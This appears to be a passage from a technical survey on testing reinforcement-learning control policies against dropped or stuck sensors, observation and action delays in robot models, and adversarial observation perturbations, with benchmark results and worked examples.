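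Both designs suit this particular corruption. When each screen has an independent 50% chance of being lost, the average outage lasts only two steps, and the chance that ten screens in a row are black is about one in a thousand. A network that receives the last ten screens therefore almost always has at least one intact screen. In an outage longer than its window, the same network would eventually receive only black screens, so success on flickering Pong does not show that a policy can handle a camera that fails for several seconds.

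They also tested robustness to unfamiliar dropouts by taking the best policies each method had learned on nine ordinary games and running them on flickering versions of the same games. Both methods lost much of their score, but the recurrent network kept a larger percentage of its original score at every level of flicker. Memory therefore helped even though neither network had been trained with missing screens.

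This comparison uses percentages of each network's own score on clean screens, averaged over the nine games. On clean screens, the recurrent network scored 2,875 in Frostbite, compared with 519 for the ordinary one, but only 3,269 in Beam Rider, compared with 6,923. A network that keeps a higher percentage of its score may therefore still have the lower score.

A black screen also differs from cart-pole's four zeros because it doesn't look like any normal moment of the game. In principle, a network trained with flicker can therefore learn that a black screen means the observation is missing, but the screen is only an unfamiliar image to a network that has never encountered one.

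### Training with dropped and stuck sensors

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues included both dropouts and frozen readings in their 2020 benchmark, the realworldrl-suite, which adds faults to simulated control tasks. They ran their experiments on four of these tasks: swinging a hanging pole upright on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The number of readings per step ranges from 5 for the cart to 78 for the four-legged robot.

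They trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, neither of which was designed for faulty sensors. D4PG learns one action for each observation, while DMPO learns a probability distribution over actions. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

In the suite, each reading has a set probability of failing at each step, independently of the others, and each failure lasts a set number of steps. During a failure, a "dropped" sensor returns zero and a "stuck" sensor returns its last value. The experiments covered failure probabilities from 1% to 70% and durations from 1 to 50 steps.

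Both faults significantly lowered the final return, but at low fault levels stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark that the underlying information is the same in both cases. This is nearly true for a policy with memory, which could recall the last value itself, but a policy without memory gets that value only if the sensor repeats it. The last value is also close to the true one during a short outage, which would explain why stuck sensors have the advantage at low fault levels.

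The agents trained under the same faults used in the evaluation, so these results do not measure test-time robustness. The gap between the two faults is more informative as a result, because agents that had thousands of episodes to get used to zeros are unlikely to have done worse just because zeros were unfamiliar. But the experiment cannot show how much of a low return comes from the information the fault removed and how much from the difficulty of learning under it.

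The suite's three standard severity levels are easy to misread. They set a failure probability of 1% with a duration of 1 step, 5% with 5 steps, and 10% with 10 steps. If a sensor can fail again only after it has recovered, it is out about 1%, 21% and 53% of the time, respectively. For the four-legged robot, at least one of the 78 readings is missing in more than half of all steps even at the lowest level. At the highest level, about 41 are missing at any moment.

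These levels belong to a combined benchmark that applies dropped sensors, stuck sensors, noise, delays, altered physics and several other disturbances at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose the lowest level so that each disturbance alone left the return close to its best value. Together, these mild disturbances lowered D4PG's return from 860 to 482 on the cart-pole task, from 999 to 788 for the four-legged robot and from 934 to 103 for the humanoid. Disturbances that do little harm alone can therefore be very harmful in combination, although the benchmark doesn't show how much of the loss the sensor faults caused.

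The suite also tests frozen readings indirectly, by making the policy repeat each action for several steps. For D4PG, this resembles repeatedly freezing every sensor. The four-legged robot tolerated repeated actions better than the cart-pole and the walker, even though it has more readings and more motors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its physical stability. That agrees with the theory above, in which the growth factor a determines how long a system can go without a reading. A dropout score therefore depends partly on the robot, so scores from different tasks are weak evidence of which policy handles missing readings better.

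### A robot that drives into a blackout

In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues make the sensor fail in a particular place instead of at a particular time. A simulated robot has 50 steps to find a pink sphere at the centre of a 10-by-10-metre maze, using only its camera. Each episode contains a square zone where every pixel of the camera image turns black. The zones measure 3, 5 or 7 metres on each side and appear at random positions.

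They compared four algorithms. PPO, introduced in the previous section, and TD3, another general-purpose method, have no memory. PPO-LSTM adds memory to PPO through a recurrent layer. DreamerV3 gets its memory from a learned world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. The table lists the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached the sphere.

| Algorithm | Trained and tested without blackouts | Trained with 3-metre zones, tested without | Trained and tested with 3-metre zones |
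|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| TD3 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| PPO-LSTM | 82.2 | 72.4 | 58.6 |

DreamerV3 had the highest success rate in every column. When trained without blackouts, it had a success rate of 73.2% in mazes with 3-metre zones. Training with the zones raised that rate by about seven points but lowered its rate in clear mazes by about four. When both policies were trained with the zones, adding zones in testing lowered PPO's success rate by less than two points and DreamerV3's by almost six. Ranking the policies by the size of this drop would favour PPO, although it reached the sphere less often.

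These averages understate the effect of a blackout, because a 3-metre zone covers only 9% of the floor and many routes avoid it. For a harder test, the experimenters removed the obstacles and placed the zone around the sphere, so the robot had to cover the last stretch blind. All four policies trained without blackouts then failed almost every time. PPO's robot drove into the zone and stopped, and its successes fell from 100 in 100 episodes to 5.

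The robot made the outage permanent by stopping inside the zone. In the tests described earlier, the sensor recovers after some number of steps whatever the policy does. Here it recovers only if the robot leaves the zone, so the policy's reaction determines how many readings the robot loses. Tests with random timing cannot reveal this kind of failure. It matters for any fault that depends on location, such as a tunnel that blocks satellite navigation or low sun that saturates a camera.

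After training with 3-metre zones, DreamerV3 reached the sphere in 87 of 100 episodes of the harder test, TD3 in 74, PPO in 71 and PPO-LSTM in 66. But PPO's robot drove in circles until it came across the sphere, and had not learned to remember where it was. The centre of the zone is only 1.5 metres from its edge, so a robot that kept its heading could have driven straight there. Circling works in an empty room but would cause collisions in a maze.

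The experiment is weak evidence on the value of memory. DreamerV3 has memory and did best, but it also differs from the other methods in size, image resolution and training procedure. PPO-LSTM also has memory, yet it was the only method that did not benefit from training with blackouts when tested on 3-metre zones in the maze. This surprised the experimenters. It happened perhaps partly because PPO-LSTM was hard to train, since it learned the camera task at only one of the learning rates they tried. DreamerV3 also did poorly in the harder test when it had trained without blackouts, despite its memory. A Kalman filter would have ignored the black images because it receives a signal when a reading is missing. DreamerV3 received no such signal, and nothing in its training had taught it that black means "no image".

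Policies can also learn poorly if they lose too much sensor data during training. PPO policies trained with 5- or 7-metre zones failed to reach the sphere even with a working camera and no obstacles. The plasma controllers described earlier had a similar weakness after training with heavy sensor loss.

A policy that succeeds more often can also crash more often. This is clearest in the study's laser-sensor experiments, where "denial" means strong Gaussian noise rather than lost readings. In mazes with 7-metre noise zones, PPO trained on clean readings reached the goal in 26 of 100 episodes, crashed in 24 and ran out of time in the other 50. PPO trained with 3-metre noise zones reached the goal in 49 and crashed in 51. The reward encouraged this risk-taking because it penalized using up all 50 steps as much as a collision. For a delivery robot that can wait for help, the policy with the lower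 success rate might be better.

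## What do delays in sensing and acting test?

With an observation delay, the policy receives a reading that may be complete and accurate but shows an earlier state. With an action delay, the reading is current, but the machine carries out an action that the policy chose some steps earlier. Most physical systems have both delays, because sensors, computers, networks and motors all take time. The delays may also vary at random, for instance when a busy wireless link holds some messages longer than others.

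### The last reading and the actions since

Suppose cart-pole's readings are two steps late and its pushes take effect one step late. The push that the policy chooses now will act on the state one step from now, which is three steps after the newest reading. The policy has already chosen the three pushes that act on the cart in between, so it needs only the newest reading and those pushes to predict that state. The same is true however the three steps are divided between sensor and motor.

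Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the general result to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003). A task with a constant observation delay of d₁ steps and a constant action delay of d₂ steps is equivalent to a task without delay that has a larger state:

x(t) = ( last known state, last d₁ + d₂ actions ).

The enlarged state grows quickly with the delay. In cart-pole, each extra step doubles the number of possible push sequences after a given reading, so there are 32 after five steps and more than a million after 20. With continuous motor commands, each step of delay adds a full set of commands to the policy's input. The simulated humanoid in the realworldrl-suite has 21 motor commands, so a delay of 20 steps would add 420 numbers to its 67 readings.

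A policy that receives only the latest reading cannot work out the current state if that reading is delayed. Suppose a five-step-old reading shows a motionless, upright pole. If the policy has pushed right five times since then, the pole now leans about 3.4° to the left and is falling. If it has pushed left five times, the pole leans just as far to the right. The policy needs to push in opposite directions in these two cases, but it receives the same reading in both.

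Liotet sorts the methods for constant delays into three groups. The first gives the policy the whole enlarged state. The second uses a model of the system to predict the present state from the enlarged state. The third, memoryless methods, uses only the last reading, and some work well in practice despite the missing information. One memoryless method, dSARSA, accounts for the delay during learning by crediting each reward to the action that was in effect at the time.

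How much a delay must cost depends on chance. In a simulator without randomness, the enlarged state determines the present state exactly, so a policy with a perfect model could do as well as it would without delay. Random events during the delay are what make some loss unavoidable. Liotet quotes a guarantee for nearly deterministic systems, in which every action has one outcome with a probability of at least 1 − ε. A policy that acts on the most likely present state loses at most

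γεR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9,900ε, while the discounted return itself cannot exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if ε is below about 1%.

An evaluator also has to decide what happens at the start of an episode, before the policy's first action takes effect. Liotet applies random actions until then. In cart-pole, 20 random pushes would tip an upright pole past its limit more than half the time, and these falls would count as failures of the policy even though it could not have prevented them.

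### An error that follows the motion

A pole turning at 1 radian per second moves 0.04 radians (2.3°) in 40 milliseconds, which is two cart-pole steps. A reading that is 40 milliseconds late therefore shows the pole 0.04 radians behind its true position, and every later reading has the same error while the pole keeps turning at that speed. White noise would put the pole too far ahead about as often as too far behind. The delay also differs from a constant bias because its error vanishes when the pole stops and changes sign when it turns back.

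Averaging is the standard remedy for white noise, but it lengthens a delay. Averaging the last 25 readings cuts white noise to a fifth, but those readings are 12 steps old on average even if the sensor has no delay. In 12 steps, a pole turning at 1 radian per second moves almost 14°, more than the 12° at which the episode ends.

The delay does the most harm when the pole swings. As the pole passes through upright from left to right, a late reading still shows it leaning left. The policy then pushes the cart left, which tips the pole further right and strengthens the swing it should damp.

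Control engineers measure how close a loop is to this point. They consider an oscillation at the frequency where the loop's response comes back just as strong as the oscillation that caused it. The phase margin is the extra lag, as a share of a 360° cycle, that the loop can tolerate at this frequency before the oscillation stops dying out. The delay margin is the same lag expressed as time:

delay margin = (phase margin / 360°) × (duration of one cycle).

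With a phase margin of 60°, the loop tolerates 167 milliseconds of extra delay if its cycle lasts one second, but only 33 milliseconds if its cycle lasts 0.2 seconds. A controller that reacts quickly can therefore have less room for delay than a slow one. Beyond the margin, the oscillation grows even if every reading is free of noise.

These definitions assume a linear loop, and a neural network is not linear. An evaluator can still measure a learned policy's delay margin by increasing the delay until the policy fails. The result applies only to the movements tested. A policy may tolerate a long delay while it balances a nearly motionless pole, but only a much shorter one while it recovers from a push.

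### Training under delay

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed observations and actions by up to 20 steps, using the same four tasks and two algorithms as in their sensor-fault experiments. Returns fell as the delay grew, by similar amounts for both kinds of delay, as the equivalence suggests. The reward at each step still differed, depending on the current state and an old action under action delay, and on an old state and the current action under observation delay.

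They also delayed the rewards, by up to 100 steps. This was far less harmful. The return dropped significantly only when the delay was near 100 steps, except on harder tasks such as the humanoid, where it dropped at shorter delays. Their explanation is that the algorithm can eventually credit a late reward to the action that earned it. A trained policy does not use rewards, so a reward delay tests the learning algorithm and does not measure the policy's robustness to late readings.

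As in the sensor-fault experiments, the agents trained under the delays on which they were scored, so the results do not measure test-time robustness.

### Delays that vary

A random delay can repeat readings or put them in the wrong order. Suppose the reading at step 10 is one step old, so it describes step 9. If the reading at step 11 is two steps old, it also describes step 9, and the policy receives the same values twice. If it is three steps old, it describes step 8, and the pole seems to have returned to an earlier position.

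Time stamps solve part of the problem by letting the controller discard any reading older than the one it already has. Observations may still freeze briefly, but they no longer jump back in time. The policy also needs each reading's age, which determines how many of its own actions it must take into account. Liotet knew of no reinforcement-learning work on observation or action delays whose length the policy cannot determine.

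A simple method is to hold every reading until its delay equals the longest possible one. The delay is then constant and the enlarged state applies again, but every reading is as late as the slowest one. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) uses the same method to control an experiment. Its robot policy needs about 170 milliseconds per calculation, and the experimenters add idle time until each delay lasts exactly eight steps, or 267 milliseconds. This makes methods easier to compare but removes the variation a robot would face in use.

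A more elaborate method, the Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (2020), which Liotet describes, changes how the policy learns. Algorithms such as SAC reuse recorded experience to save data. Under delay, each recorded state includes actions still waiting to take effect, which an earlier version of the policy chose and the current version might not. The method replaces these with the current policy's choices. This requires no new experiments because an action doesn't affect the readings until the delay has passed. The method learns from much less data. It addresses random delays, such as those that arise when a flying robot exchanges readings and commands with a computer over WiFi.

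### When the calculation itself takes too long

For many recent robot policies, the largest delay is computing time. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used a VLA called π0.5, which took 76 milliseconds per calculation on a desktop graphics card, but the robots needed a new command every 20 milliseconds.

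The same model can have different delays on different systems. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives 150 milliseconds for π0.5 and 206 for SmolVLA, a much smaller model. In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured 99 milliseconds for π0.5, but the network added about 40, and data processing and logging another 30, for a total of about 170. A delay given in steps means little without the control rate, because 170 milliseconds is five steps at 30 commands per second but eight at 50.

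Published speeds often cover only part of the delay. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 calculations per second, but its timing starts with the images already on the graphics card and excludes communication. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines inference delay to exclude the time a sensor takes to deliver its reading.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured more of the chain from sensing to acting on a physical robot. Camera images were about 50 milliseconds old when they reached the computer, the calculation took 62 milliseconds, and the arm took another 15 to follow the command. These delays add up to 127 milliseconds, excluding network and queueing time. A faster version of the model cut the calculation to 22 milliseconds, which shortens the total by less than a third. The joint readings were only 26 milliseconds old on arrival,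 so they were about 24 milliseconds more recent than the images they were paired with. A test that delays all readings equally does not reproduce this mismatch.

### Acting in chunks

VLAs usually bridge the gap between slow calculations and fast control by returning a chunk, a sequence of future actions. The robot carries out some of these before it switches to a new chunk. This adds a delay of its own, because the later actions in a chunk rest on an increasingly old image. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and each calculation takes L steps, the average age of the image behind an action is

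(H − 1)/2 + L steps.

With 25 actions per chunk at 50 commands per second, that would be 240 milliseconds even if the calculation took no time.

In synchronous execution, the robot stops while it waits for the next chunk of actions. In asynchronous execution, it keeps moving on the old chunk, but the new one may follow a different plan. If the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, an abrupt switch jerks the arm, and averaging the two plans may steer it into the obstacle.

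Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking (RTC) to prevent such jumps. The method fixes the actions the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready, then generates the rest of the chunk to fit them. The old plan has less influence on later actions, so the robot can still react to the new image. Because the delay varies, RTC assumes a delay as long as the longest of the last ten. Guiding the new chunk this way raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. In *Same Path, Less Time*, the same kind of guidance takes 1.79 times as long as an ordinary calculation and lengthens the delay from three steps to six.

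The first tests of RTC were in simulation, on 12 tasks that involve motions such as throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of zero to four steps. RTC was more robust to delay than all the alternatives. The next tests were 480 episodes on physical two-armed robots, with six tasks including folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. These tests added 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay of about six steps, for totals of about 6, 11 and 16 steps.

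The score was throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. RTC's throughput did not fall at either added delay, while synchronous execution's fell steadily. Two methods that average overlapping chunks could not run with the added delay, because the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. RTC was faster than synchronous execution even after the experimenters subtracted the pauses, so avoiding pauses was not its only advantage.

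This is strong evidence that RTC prevents the jerks and pauses that delay causes. It is weaker evidence that the robot can act on old images, for two reasons. Most of the objects stay still until the robot touches them, so an old image still shows where they are. The robot could also retry after a mistake in every task except the candle task.

### Moving targets

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on moving targets with delays of 0 to 250 milliseconds, running 200 episodes per condition. In simulation, a robot drops a package into a basket, sets a bowl down on a plate, picks up a bowl or opens a drawer while the target travels around a closed path. The models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, so the benchmark tested unfamiliar motion as well as unfamiliar delay.

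With nearly stationary targets, a delay of 200 milliseconds lowered π0.5's success by only a few percentage points. When the targets moved at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered its success at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%, but its success at picking up a bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74%. A plate at that speed moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the bowl must land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. The package can land further off target because the basket it goes into is 12.2 centimetres wide.

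In these tests the robot stopped during each calculation, so the delay made the images old and also slowed the arm by adding pauses. Wen and colleagues separated the two effects with a form of asynchronous execution that removes the pauses but leaves the images equally old. With a 200-millisecond delay, this raised π0.5's success at dropping the package from 48.5% to 81.5%, so most of the loss had come from the pauses.

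They also found that a delay affects success much as a faster target does. For each model and task, they fitted a factor λ by which the target would have to speed up to do the same damage:

λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in the age of the images) + b × (waiting steps per executed action).

Here a measures sensitivity to old images and b measures sensitivity to pauses. For π0.5, the formula's predicted success rates were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at delays left out of the fit. The table applies the fitted values to a delay of 200 milliseconds with five actions per chunk.

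| Task (π0.5) | Speed factor with old images only | Speed factor with old images and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop package into basket | 1.08 | 1.55 |
| Set bowl on plate | 1.66 | 1.92 |
| Pick up bowl | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| Open drawer | 0.94 | 2.07 |

The drawer task seems the most sensitive to delay if the robot pauses and the least sensitive if it does not. A delay test therefore has to specify what the robot does while it waits. The formula fits less well for GR00T N1.7, another of the models, partly because that model often failed when the experimenters only moved the target's starting position.

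More frequent updates can outweigh a short delay. When π0.5 took 50 milliseconds to calculate its actions but started a new chunk of actions at every step, it succeeded in 70% of episodes with a plate moving at 12.5 centimetres per second. When the calculation was instantaneous but a new chunk started only every five steps, it succeeded in 51.5%. The images behind its actions were on average 50 milliseconds old in the first case and 100 milliseconds old in the second.

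The best model depended on the target's speed. With a 200-millisecond delay and pauses, π0.5 did best on the slowest baskets and plates. On faster ones, MolmoAct2, the third model, was best at dropping the package, and GR00T N1.7 was best at setting down the bowl. The best policy can therefore differ between two tests with the same delay if their targets move at different speeds.

### Predicting the present

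FutureRTC deals with old images by using a learned model to predict the camera image and joint readings at the start of the new chunk. The model predicts them from the enlarged state, which here consists of the last image, the last joint readings and the actions the robot will carry out in the meantime. The VLA stays unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with SmolVLA on simulated tasks in which the objects start stationary. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

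| What the robot does with a late chunk | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts it from the first action | 26.1 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Skips the actions whose time has passed | 70.3 | 64.5 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Uses RTC | 69.7 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 58.7 |
| Computes it from predicted joint positions and the old image | 45.9 | 18.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Computes it from predicted joint positions and a predicted image (full FutureRTC) | 75.8 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 69.4 |

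Most of the damage in the first row comes from executing outdated actions. The chunk was planned from an old position, but the robot starts it from the beginning even though it has since moved. Skipping the outdated actions requires no prediction or training, and it raises success at 20 steps from 0.7% to 56.2%. An evaluator who delays a chunk without skipping these actions would conclude that the policy cannot handle delay, even though the failures come mostly from how the robot executes the chunk.

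The prediction adds another 13 percentage points at 20 steps, and it needs the image as well as the joint positions. The comparison somewhat favours FutureRTC, because its predictor was trained on a range of delays and the VLA in the second and third rows was not. On the physical robot, FutureRTC had the highest success rates of the four methods tested, both at the normal delay of 170 milliseconds and with 150 milliseconds added.

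Prediction is easiest when the robot causes most of the changes in view, because they follow from actions it has already chosen. Regular motion is also predictable. On the 12 simulated tasks that Black and colleagues had designed, where objects fly and fall, the method lost only 3% in success between zero and four steps of delay. But if someone knocks the plate aside after the last image, neither that image nor the robot's actions contain information about the change, so the robot will reach for the old position until a new image arrives.

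## What do adversarial perturbations test?

In an adversarial test, a program chooses the sign, size and timing of observation errors to reduce the policy's performance as much as possible within the attack budget ε.

The most harmful error depends on the controller, as the line-following robot shows. Suppose its camera can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. If the robot corrects a tenth, half or all of the reported distance at each step, the most harmful error is a constant one, which holds the robot 10 centimetres from the line. If the robot overcorrects (k = 1.5), the most harmful error changes sign at every step, in time with the robot's swings, and pushes it 30 centimetres to either side. White noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres gave the overcorrecting robot a typical distance of only 17.3 centimetres.

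### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). At each step, the adversary picks a reading from B(s), a set of permitted readings around the true state s. The policy acts on that reading, but the system still evolves from s. In most experiments, B(s) contains every reading that differs from s by at most ε in each component.

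Against a fixed policy, choosing the errors is itself a reinforcement-learning task. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false reading, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The policy simply becomes part of the adversary's environment. The policy's worst-case return W therefore satisfies

W(s) = minimum over o in B(s) of the average of [ r + γ·W(s′) ],

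where the policy chooses its action from o, and r and s′ are the reward and next state that this action produces in the true state s. The second term makes the adversary plan ahead: it can let the policy earn a good reward now if that leads to a worse state. An evaluator can start from any guess for W and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error in the guess by γ or less, so for a small task a computer can find the worst case to any desired accuracy.

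In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied adversarial perturbations to a policy that moves across a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps. The policy reached the goal when its readings were correct. When the adversary could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one, it repeatedly led the policy into a trap. The policy was an exact table, not a neural network, so the weakness came from the route it took.

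Finding the best policy is harder because the worst adversary changes with the policy. The 2020 paper proves that an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest worst-case return from every state, need not exist. In its three-state example, the best policy when observations are correct takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. An adversary that reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when it is 2 or 3, makes this policy choose wrongly every time, so its return is zero. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some return. In some tasks, a policy can do better from one state only by doing worse from another, so the ranking of two policies can depend on where episodes start, even with a perfect adversary. According to earlier work reviewed in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy with the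 best average return can be found if the distribution of starting states is known.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem by assuming that no permitted error can change which action is best. An optimal robust policy then exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. In cart-pole, this assumption fails near upright, where it matters most. A motionless pole leaning half a degree left needs the opposite push from one leaning half a degree right, so even a budget of 1° breaks the assumption unless the adversary is not allowed to perturb observations near upright.

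### From one-step attacks to learned adversaries

A robot with dozens of continuous readings has too many states for the exact calculation, so evaluators approximate the worst adversary. The cheapest methods consider only the current action. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates, for each reading, whether an increase or a decrease would do more to turn the policy away from its preferred action. It then shifts every reading by the full ε in that direction:

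o = s + ε·sign(gradient of the policy's loss).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Neither method accounts for how much a perturbation affects the episode's outcome.

The 2020 paper introduced two other attacks. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks for the reading that changes the action most. Robust Sarsa (RS) first learns to predict the return that follows each action, then looks for the reading that triggers the action with the lowest predicted return.

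The learned adversary from 2021 is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a shift for each sensor reading. PPO trains it to lower the policy's return over the whole episode. This training doesn't require access to the policy's internal calculations, but it does require running the policy for many episodes before the test can begin.

The table shows average returns from the 2021 paper for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker (Walker2d), a four-legged robot (Ant) and a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah). The budgets apply to rescaled readings. SA-PPO, the training method from the 2020 paper, is PPO with an added penalty for the largest change in action that a permitted error can cause.

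| Robot and budget | Training | Clean | Random errors | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
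| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Within each row, all the attacks had the same budget, so the differences come from how the errors were chosen. On Ant and HalfCheetah, RS brought the PPO robots almost to a halt, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. An evaluator who tested only random errors would have preferred PPO to SA-PPO for both robots, but one who tested the learned adversary would have preferred SA-PPO.

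The penalty in SA-PPO rests on a theorem in the 2020 paper, which limits the loss under any adversary to

2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R·D,

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and D, between 0 and 1, is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted error can cause. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 19,800·D, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.5%. It explains why a smooth policy should be safer, but it says little about the returns in the table.

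Smoothness also doesn't remove every weakness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, the wider bridge is the better choice, however steadily the traveller walks. A policy learns to make such choices only if its training accounts for the long-term consequences of bad readings.

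The 2021 paper therefore trains the policy and a learned adversary in alternation. With memory and the smoothness penalty added, the policy scored 5,359 on Ant with clean readings and 3,765 under the most harmful of six types of attack. On HalfCheetah, the corresponding scores were 6,157 and 4,806. Memory alone did not help. A policy with memory but no robust training fell from 5,609 to −886 on HalfCheetah under attack. The drawback of alternating training is that it needs about twice as many simulator steps, as Nakanishi and colleagues point out. Their method avoids the extra steps by deriving the adversary from the policy's value estimates.

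Training on weaker attacks can be worse than no adversarial training. In the 2020 paper, PPO scored 3,168 with clean readings on a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper). After training in which a simple attack altered half the readings, it scored 174. Attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the policy learns nothing, while attacks that are too weak do not make it robust (*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

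### Stronger evaluations since 2025

Li and colleagues compared standard training with training against the strongest adversary, using six types of attack on four robots. One of the attacks, PA-AD, has two parts. The first learns which direction to push the policy's action, and the second calculates the false reading that pushes it there. The table gives each policy's lowest average return and the attack that produced it.

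| Robot and budget | Training | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Standard | 3,081 | 79 | Learned adversary |
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Adversarial | 2,101 | 1,001 | RS |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Standard | 4,662 | 336 | PA-AD |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Adversarial | 2,095 | 1,270 | Learned adversary |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Standard | 5,048 | −213 | Learned adversary |
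| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Adversarial | 1,412 | 1,079 | Learned adversary |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | Standard | 5,381 | −3,107 | PA-AD |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | Adversarial | 1,709 | 1,648 | Learned adversary |

The most harmful attack depends on both the robot and how the policy was trained, although some of the gaps between attacks are small compared with the variation between episodes. The standard Hopper policy's return was 823 under PA-AD and 79 under the learned adversary, but on Ant PA-AD was more harmful, with a return of −3,107 compared with −1,398. Both methods search for the attack that gives the lowest return over the whole episode, so these gaps mean that each failed to find a much more harmful attack on one of the robots, and there may be others that neither found.

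On Ant, the adversarially trained policy kept 96% of its return under attack, but its return without an attack was less than a third of the standard policy's. Li and colleagues attribute this low return to the learning process, because standard and adversarial training have the same ideal solution in their model. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many local optima, where the policy is robust but performs poorly and no small change improves it. They instead adjusted the adversary's strength during training, which gave better results than using the strongest adversary throughout.

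### Why a weak attack makes a policy look robust

No attack can push a policy's return below its worst case, so the lowest return found across any number of attacks is an upper bound on the worst-case return. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but an attack may fail either because the policy is robust or because the attack was poor.

In the 2020 paper, a PPO policy for Walker2d scored 4,620 with clean readings, 4,480 with random errors, 4,469 under the MAD attack and 4,589 under an attack that used the value estimates from the policy's own training. The RS attack, with the same budget, lowered the score to 914, whereas none of the other perturbations had reduced it by more than about 3%.

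Running more test episodes does not solve this problem. Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 episodes in 2026, but their attacks were FGSM, PGD and one that changes only the most influential readings, so none of them optimized over later time steps. Their score is the average return over several budgets divided by the clean return, so 1 means no loss. For DQN on the lunar-landing game, FGSM gave 0.793 and PGD gave 0.848, so PGD did less damage even though it searches more thoroughly. This can happen because both methods aim to change the current action, and the perturbation that does this best need not lower the return most. Their PGD also takes ten steps of ε/10 each, so it changes a reading by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

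Some of their high scores have other explanations. On lunar landing, PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to small errors that happened to help a poorly trained policy. In their driving game, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and also with every defence they tried, including one that altered the readings so much that another policy kept only about a sixth of its return. This PPO policy most likely takes the same actions whatever the readings are.

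Defences can create the same false impression. Averaging the readings over three steps raised SAC's score under PGD on lunar landing from 0.590 to 0.752, but the attack targeted only the policy's network and did not account for the averaging. An attacker who knew about the averaging could hold each error for three steps. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for policies with learned world models, cites earlier studies in which a defence's apparent success depended strongly on the test, and recommends attacks adapted to the defence.

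Sampling error can also make the upper bound too low. In the 2021 paper, the returns of SA-PPO on Walker2d under the learned adversary had a standard deviation of 1,136 over 50 episodes, so the average has a standard error of about 160. If an evaluator tried 100 equally harmful adversaries and reported the lowest average, that average would typically be about 400 too low. Rerunning the chosen adversary on fresh episodes removes this bias.

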